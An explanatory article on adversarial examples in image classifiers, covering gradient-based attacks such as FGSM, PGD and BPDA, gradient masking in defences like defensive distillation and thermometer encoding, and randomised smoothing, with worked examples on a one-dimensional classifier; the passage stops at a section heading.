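# Gradient masking and randomised defences against adversarial examples

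## Adversarial examples, gradients and what an attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record. An image-recognition network that had labelled the original a panda labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

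By 2020, more than 3,000 papers had been written on adversarial examples. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, complained that it was often unclear which of the proposed defences made models harder to fool and which only made the usual attacks fail. Two families of defence account for much of that doubt. Some defences make the model's gradient, which guides most attacks, useless to an attacker; researchers call this gradient masking. Others add randomness to the input or the model, or take a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Noise also makes gradients less useful to an attacker, so a randomised defence can do well in a test without making the model much harder to fool.

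### A classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Many of the field's results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers.

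Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct class is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

An attacker leaves the weights alone and works on the pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, and each slope tells the attacker whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that training already relies on, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, then takes a single step:

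$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can have such a large effect using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is about $96m$. If each value moves in a random direction instead, most of the moves cancel, and the typical shift is only about $1.7m$ when the weights are all of similar size. The attacker's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from knowing the direction, which is why hiding it looks like a defence.

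Deep networks are apparently close enough to linear for the single-step attack to work. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on inputs whose standard deviation was about 0.5, the attack produced an error rate of 87.15% on a CIFAR-10 network.

### Budgets and projected gradient descent

An attacker with no limits could replace the image of the panda with one of a gibbon, so every test sets a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. On the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, the ℓ∞ budget allows a colour value of 100 to become anything from 92 to 108.

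Scores under different budgets are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Scores under a very large budget also mean little. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey.

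Even the small budgets are a crude measure of what people notice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) observe in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to a viewer but can be a huge change by these norms.

A single gradient step rarely makes the best use of a budget, because the slopes change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

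$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. In ℓ∞ this is just clipping. Take the colour value of 100 again, with steps of 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108; a fifth would make it 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. If the slope then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 106. (A real attack also keeps every value between 0 and 255.)

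PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. To test whether it gets stuck at points where the loss is well below the maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack, and it is based on networks where following the gradient does increase the loss.

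### Robust accuracy and the usual baseline

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that survive. The error in this procedure goes one way. An attack that misses an adversarial example makes the model look better than it is, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. (Certificates, which rest on proof, bound it from below.)

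To tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, the third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. On their leaderboard, RobustBench, an undefended network classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

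A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses in a defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and proof that each has converged, according to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leaderboard's top network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the add-on with a smooth substitute when computing gradients reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the add-on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model.

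The baseline for nearly every comparison is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds.

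Training on random noise is no substitute for training on adversarial examples. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on single-step adversarial examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random changes of the same size instead, the error rate on adversarial examples was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

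According to Mucsányi and colleagues, adversarial training with $T$ attack steps per batch needs $T+1$ forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Across 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The network with the best score on the leaderboard, 73.71%, was adversarially trained and used 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists its developers first for CIFAR-10.

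### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn. If a defence shifts each image by a few pixels at random, for example, the attacker knows the range of shifts but not the shift that the next image will get. This attacker normally runs PGD using the defended model's own gradient, so masking that gradient hinders this attacker most directly.

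A transfer attacker does not need the defender's gradient. This attacker makes adversarial examples against another model, whose gradient is fully available, and relies on different models often making the same mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) carried out such an attack using only the target model's labels. They used the target to label 100 images of handwritten digits, then trained a substitute model on them. They then used the substitute's gradients to make a new variant of each image, labelled those with the target too, and retrained. Each round doubled the collection, so three rounds took 800 queries. Adversarial examples made against the substitute fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time, though the perturbations were large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

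The query attacker also sends inputs and reads outputs, but attacks the target without using a substitute. One method estimates the gradient numerically by changing one pixel value slightly, measuring how much the output probabilities change, and repeating this for every other value. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for one estimate. The method needs probabilities or scores because such a small change hardly ever alters the predicted label. Other query attacks try random changes instead and keep the ones that help. None of these attacks needs a gradient from the defender, though they tend to be weaker than attacks that have one.

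For a model behind a web service, the white-box attacker is not very realistic, because the company keeps the weights secret. The case for testing against one anyway is that a white-box attacker can do everything the other two can. A defence that holds here should hold against them as well. It also follows that a properly run white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD behaves as it should:

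| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Model that supplied the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Single step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Attacks reduce accuracy more when they take more steps, and when they use the network's own gradient instead of one from another network. AutoAttack later lowered the published network's accuracy only slightly further, to 44.04%.

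### Hiding the direction, or changing the answer

The term gradient masking comes from the same 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues, who used it for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot illustrate it with a hypothetical classifier that reports probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. Suppose it instead reports only the most likely class, "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But the classifier still gets the same images wrong, and an attacker who finds them through a substitute model succeeds just as often as before.

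Gradient masking often arises by accident. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on single-step adversarial examples of size 0.15 and attacked it at size 0.3. Examples made with the network's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those made on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time, even though the network's own gradient should give the stronger attack. When they trained at size 0.3, this anomaly almost disappeared, with both rates below 1.5% at the same attack size.

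Adversarial training can mask gradients if the training attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the PGD version does not. A more recent case is on the RobustBench leaderboard, where a defence built from differential equations on top of an existing robust network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding attacks transferred from the underlying network cut this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the underlying network scores by itself.

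Randomised defences aim instead to make a model harder to fool. Some make the answer vary from run to run, so a perturbation that works against one draw of the noise may fail against the next. Others return the majority answer over many draws, which may differ from the model's answer for a single image. An attacker who computes a gradient from only one draw gets a poor estimate of the direction that works on average, so the classification that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, now the standard one, counts "stochastic gradients" as one kind of obfuscated gradient (masking that follows from the way a defence is built). Attackers usually improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over many draws.

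Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers with zero gradients and classifiers with any randomness from RobustBench. They wrote that averaging the gradient often works for attacking randomised classifiers but may not be enough. They also noted that the share of inputs a model gets right has no single meaning if the model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. They accepted that randomness can improve robustness and support proofs of it, and offered to lift the ban once there was a reliable standard test.

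## What each defence changes: one small classifier defended three ways

A classifier that takes a single number is enough to show the difference between hiding a gradient and making a model harder to fool. Suppose it outputs "positive" for any $x$ above 0 and "negative" for any $x$ below. The input is $x = 0.5$, the true label is positive, and the attacker may move the input by up to 1, to anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. With no defence, the classifier labels 0.5 correctly, and the attacker can fool it by moving the input below 0.

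PGD needs a slope to follow. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 62% at $x = 0.5$. The cross-entropy loss there is 0.47 and its slope is −0.38, so the loss rises as $x$ falls. With steps of 0.25, PGD moves $x$ to 0.25, 0, −0.25 and then −0.5, where the projection keeps it.

### A step in place of the score

Now suppose the defender reports a probability of exactly 1 for every $x$ above 0 and exactly 0 for every $x$ below. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so PGD stays at 0.5 however many steps it takes. An evaluator who ran only this attack would count the input as robust. But the classifier gives every input the same answer as before, including the wrong answer at −0.5. An attacker can take the direction from the old smooth probability, walk to −0.5, and submit the result to the defended classifier, much as a substitute model defeats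 the classifier that reports only "airplane". (BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, applies this idea to a masked layer inside a network.)

A diagram in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) shows the decision boundary lying farther from the input in a robust model, while in a masked model only the gradient changes. The small classifier's boundary is 0.5 from the input both before and after the defence.

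The step can be finer than this. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, rounded the input up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing it to the model. The graph of this function looks like a straight line from a distance, but it is a staircase, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. On the number line, this rounding could change the classifier's answer only for inputs within 1/255 of the boundary. CLEVER, which samples gradients to estimate how large a perturbation a model can withstand, would sample only zero gradients and rate the model as highly robust.

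Masking can also appear in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, which is also a two-class task. Against three convolutional networks, PGD and two related attacks failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, because numerical instability made backpropagation return gradients of zero.

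Rounding can do the same to the classifier on the line. If its score is $40x$ instead of $x$, the probability of "positive" at $x = 0.5$ differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero, although the boundary is still at 0. Mahmood and colleagues got their attacks working again with a loss based on the difference between the two classes' raw scores.

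### One draw of noise

The second defence adds a fresh random number $z$ from $N(0,1)$ to the input each time it classifies. The answer is "positive" when $x + z$ is above 0, which happens with probability $\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is 69.1% at $x = 0.5$ and 30.9% at $x = -0.5$. An attacker who does not know the draw can do no better than $x = -0.5$, because the chance of a right answer falls as $x$ falls. Without noise, accuracy was 100% on the clean input and 0% under attack, so the defence loses 30.9 points on the clean input and gains 30.9 points under attack.

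None of this gain comes from a spoiled gradient. With the smooth probability, the loss has a negative slope at every noisy copy $x + z$, so even a single draw gives the attacker the right direction. The defence turns a fixed answer into a probability. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines the loss of such a classifier as its probability of giving the wrong label, and its adversarial risk as the average of that loss after the attacker moves each input to the worst point in the budget.

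The gain under attack equals the loss on clean inputs only because 0.5 is half the attacker's budget. An input at 0.9 loses 18.4 percentage points of accuracy when clean and gains 46.0 under attack, while an input at 0.2 loses 42.1 and gains 21.2. An input at 2 was already safe without noise, since the attacker could move it no lower than 1, and adding noise cuts its accuracy under attack from 100% to 84.1%.

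So whether noise helps overall depends on where the inputs lie. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, works through a similar example with a whole population of inputs. Positive inputs follow $N(1,1)$, negative inputs follow $N(-1,1)$, and the undefended boundary is at 0. The noise has a mean of 1, so it also shifts inputs to the right on average. The defender then moves the boundary to suit the shifted inputs and takes a majority vote. The last column of the table gives the paper's measure of robustness, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The figures are for a budget of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper's appendix.

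| Stage | Right on clean inputs | Right under attack, of all inputs | Right under attack, of those right when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Noise, boundary moved to suit it | 76.0% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

Measured only on inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack, robustness rises by 11 points when noise is added, then falls back as the defender recovers accuracy. But the classifier gets exactly half of all inputs right under attack at every stage. Measured robustness rises only because the noise makes the classifier fail on more clean inputs, which are then excluded from the count. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, describe the robustness observed in such defences as a result of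 added errors. At a smaller attack budget of 0.5, adding noise and refitting the boundary reduces the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack from 69.1% with no defence to 63.8%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, some fixed classifier is always at least as accurate under attack as the noisy one. The fixed classifier computes the probability that the noisy one would answer "positive", and answers "positive" if that probability is above a threshold. Whatever the threshold, the attacker does best by making the noisy classifier as unlikely as possible to give the right answer. The noisy classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' accuracies under attack over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one fixed classifier must match or beat it. On the line, a threshold of 0.3 puts the boundary at −0.52.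 The attacker can then no longer change the answer for the input at 0.5, but the classifier does worse on negative inputs near the boundary.

### A vote over many draws

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the majority answer. Given enough copies, the vote at $x$ is "positive" whenever $\Phi(x)$ exceeds one half, that is, when $x$ is above 0, so the boundary is back where it was originally. The classifier again gets 0.5 right (a vote over 101 copies fails there less than once in 10,000 tries) and −0.5 wrong, so the gain under attack is lost too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that smoothing leaves any two-class linear classifier unchanged in any number of dimensions.

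Voting does make a difference when the decision regions are irregular. Suppose the classifier also outputs "negative" in a pocket from 0.60 to 0.65. An attacker who starts at 0.5 now needs to move only 0.1 to fool the classifier without voting. At 0.625, the middle of the pocket, a noisy copy falls below 0 with probability 26.6% and into the pocket with probability 2.0%. The classifier therefore gets about 29% of the copies wrong, and the vote is still right. A pocket centred at 0.625 would have to be about 0.6 wide to make the vote there wrong.

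The pocket still pulls the vote a little towards "negative" everywhere, and the boundary moves from 0 to about 0.042. Inputs in that narrow strip were right before and are now wrong. For the input at 0.5, the nearest wrong answer is now 0.458 away instead of 0.1 (the formula of Cohen and colleagues guarantees 0.44 of that). With the pocket in place, the chance of a right answer at $x = 0.5$ against the best possible attack is:

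| Defence | No attack | Budget 0.3 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Step in place of the score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One draw of noise | 67.2% | 56.1% | 29.8% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The step changes the classifier's gradient but not its decision regions. Adding a single draw of noise makes the answers random, so each input has a probability of receiving a given label. Taking a vote over many noisy draws makes the answers fixed again, but it can also change the decision regions, and it protects an input completely only when it does. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) illustrates the same effect in two dimensions, where smoothing evens out a jagged boundary and leaves nearby inputs farther from it.

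A vote removes thin regions of correct answers just as easily. Suppose the positive class occupies only the interval from 0 to 1. Even noisy copies of its midpoint land inside it only 38% of the time, so the vote is "negative" everywhere. With half as much noise, the figure is 68% and the class survives. In general, an interval survives only if it is wider than about 1.35 times the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$.

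*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proved that bounded regions shrink this way in higher dimensions too, and found signs of the same effect on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.12$, smoothed networks were 93.4% accurate on their best class and 67.8% on their worst. With $\sigma = 1$ the figures were 72.8% and 20.8%, so the gap doubled. Cats fared much worse than ships. According to *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), this is because cat images lie more often in bounded, convex regions, while ship images lie mostly in regions that expand as the noise grows.

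### What a line cannot show

Random guessing works on a line because there are only two directions. A quarter of the points from −0.5 to 1.5 are already below 0, so running PGD from twenty random starts would defeat the step defence 99.7% of the time. Images have far too many directions for this. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random perturbation must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case one to change a linear classifier's answer, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and extended the result to boundaries that curve only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. If the boundary is 0.5 away in ℓ2, a random perturbation must be about 28 long to cross it, so an attack with a budget of 1 has no realistic chance of crossing it by guessing. Masking can therefore completely stop a naive attack on images, even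 if a few guesses would expose the same masking on a line.

The example on the line also understates how noisy gradients can be, because every random draw gives the attacker the same direction. With a curved score in thousands of dimensions, the gradient may point in quite different directions at different noisy copies of the input.

The noise is also much larger relative to the attack in many dimensions than on the line, where a typical draw is about as large as the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the comparison for a linear model that gets 1% of noisy inputs wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$. The nearest error is 0.23 from the clean input, but in 3,072 dimensions a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The calculations above still hold for a linear model, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary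 affects the classification, and that part behaves exactly like noise on a line.

For a neural network, training on noisy images matters a great deal, because the vote at an image depends almost entirely on the network's predictions at points far from that image, where ordinary training gives it no examples. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues took votes from CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy was 0% on eight of the ten classes and 72% on the best one. Without the vote, accuracy on every class was between 78% and 96%.

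Thin pockets may also be a poor model of real networks' errors. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images and found that the errors near an image often fill what looks like a half-space, everything on one side of a nearly flat boundary, though some slices looked more complicated. Errors found with random noise lay in the same connected region as errors found with PGD. Voting barely moves a nearly flat boundary, so the pocket example probably exaggerates what voting alone does for a network. Training on noise can move the boundary, and in Ford and colleagues' experiments it increased the average distance to the nearest error.

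Finally, randomness has less room to help with two classes on a line than it does elsewhere. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) showed that with more than two classes, a randomised classifier can have a lower adversarial risk than the best fixed one. Suppose three equally common inputs with different labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The attacker can bring any two of them to the same point, but no point is within reach of all three. A fixed classifier must fail on at least one input of every pair, so it gets at most one of the three right under attack. A classifier that picks at random between the two labels wherever two inputs can meet gets each input right at least half the time, which raises average accuracy under attack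 from 33% to 50%. Three inputs on a line cannot produce this gap. If every two of them can meet, all three can meet at a single point, where the probabilities of the three labels add up to at most 1, so average accuracy under attack cannot exceed 33%.

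## Gradient masking: defences that hide or break the gradient

On a number line, a defender can hide the gradient by replacing a smooth score with a step. Neural networks allow other methods. Some defences put an operation with no useful derivative in front of the network, or make its scores so extreme that standard floating-point arithmetic rounds the derivative to zero. Others use such a long chain of calculations that the derivative becomes too small or too large to use. Training can also give a network a misleading gradient. The adversarial examples still exist in every case, and attackers have found ways around all of these defences.

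### Defensive distillation and rounding to zero

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It changes the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores $z_i$ (called logits) into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

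The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. The second network then classifies new inputs at temperature 1. On handwritten digits, this method cut the success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

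Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the change in temperature. Training at $T = 100$ divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large. The logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100, so the probabilities become extreme.

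Suppose the correct class's logit would normally exceed another class's by 8. The other class then gets a probability of about $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. After distillation the gap is 800, and $e^{-800}$ is about $10^{-347}$. The smallest positive number 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. All these slopes are now exactly zero, and backpropagation multiplies everything else by them, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero too.

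Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. This does not change which class scores highest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With two smaller changes to the attack, they made the distilled network output a wrong class of their choice on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

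Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids the softmax altogether. The attacker picks a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is positive until the target class has the highest logit, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker wants. The attack succeeded on every image in both digits and CIFAR-10, but it needed larger changes than before. The average ℓ2 length rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature did not increase the distance needed on digits (the correlation was −0.05), although it had cut the older attack's success rate from 91% at $T = 1$ to 0.5% at $T = 100$.

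Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by 100.

Transfer attacks also defeat distillation. Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed with the distilled network's own gradient but succeeded with a substitute's at every temperature they tried. Carlini and Wagner transferred examples from an ordinary network by requiring a larger lead $\kappa$. Nearly all of them worked on another ordinary network at $\kappa = 20$, and on a distilled one at $\kappa = 40$. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the defence's inventors, accepts that distillation destroyed gradients the attacks needed instead of reducing the network's errors.

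The same rounding caused the zero gradients in the undefended ballot classifiers. Mahmood and colleagues worked through the arithmetic for one image of a marked bubble. Its logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which makes the probability of the wrong class about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The computer rounded this to zero, so the gradient was zero too. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which makes the probability about $10^{-16}$. This was not rounded to zero, and PGD can use the resulting gradient, however small, because it needs only the sign of each slope.

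An improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one of their networks classifying 16.8% of images correctly at ε = 4/255 and 64.7% at ε = 16/255, even though a larger ε can only help the attacker. With a loss based on the gap between the two logits, accuracy was 0% at both values of ε.

However, zero gradients do not prove that a model is weak. The same type of network, trained on simpler ballot images, scored 100% under the cross-entropy attack at every budget, even when the attacker could change each pixel completely. Attacking with the logit loss instead reduced the score to 0% at that unlimited budget and 92.1% at 32/255, but caused no errors at 8/255.

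### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong because of numerical faults or operations that have no derivative. Many defences put such an operation in front of the network to clean up the image. Suppose a defender rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 109, 110 and 111 all become 96, so the slope there is zero.

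Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards and uses a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. If the preprocessing step $g$ returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is to pretend that it returns the input unchanged, which gives it a derivative of 1. For a network $f$ and a current image $\hat{x}$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

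The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the undefended network's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to take a step from the original image. In the rounding example, if these steps increase the value, two steps of 2 raise it from 110 to 114. The defence rounds 114 to 128, so a change of 4 in the image changes the network's input by 32.

Athalye and colleagues used this substitute against JPEG compression and rounding of the colour values. These were two of five image transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five, although they also had to average over its randomness.

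When $g$ changes its input too much for this shortcut, the attacker can use any differentiable function that behaves like it. Thermometer encoding, from Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, is an example. It replaces each colour value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a list of $l$ digits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

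With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a colour value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The aim was to make the network respond less linearly to small changes, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. But each digit is a step function of the colour value, so PGD gets no gradient through it. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed their own attack, which searches over the encoded digits, and used it for both training and testing.

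On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), their attack left 50% accuracy on a network that used the encoding without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp on the backward pass:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

At an input of 0.66, the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four are flat, so the backward pass adds up the network's gradients for the first six digits. This approximation is crude, but the attack using it reduced accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

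With adversarial training, Buckman and colleagues reported about 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%, so the encoding had made the network worse. Adversarial training depends on a strong attack, and because of the encoding, Buckman and colleagues had to train against a weak one. In their own tests, examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network had reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the level under their white-box attack, which was a warning that the white-box attack was weak.

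Attackers usually need to keep the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

### Long chains of computation

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives, one for each step of a calculation. If each of 1,000 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the result is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With a factor of 1.1, the result is about $2 \times 10^{41}$, which is too large to store in 32 bits. Athalye and colleagues call these vanishing and exploding gradients. They often arise in defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run.

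PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is, to search for a more probable image within a small distance of the input. The classifier then labels that image instead. The idea is that adversarial examples are improbable images, so the search should undo the perturbation. Song and colleagues proposed PixelDefend and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because its gradient vanished and took a lot of computation. BPDA avoids both problems by running the search on the forward pass and skipping it on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

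Attackers can also get around such a search by reparameterisation. Suppose the defence $g$ moves every image to a nearby point in a set of "natural" images. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ that produces only images in that set, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then looks for a $z$ for which $h(z)$ is close to the original image but fools the classifier. Because the defence doesn't change $h(z)$, the attacker never needs the gradient of $g$.

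Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. The generative network itself serves as $h$. They found images of digits that the network could produce and that fooled the classifier, so a perfect search would have left the defence with 0% accuracy. The real search does not return these images exactly, and its errors left the defence with 55% accuracy against a second attack, which used BPDA.

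### The count from 2018

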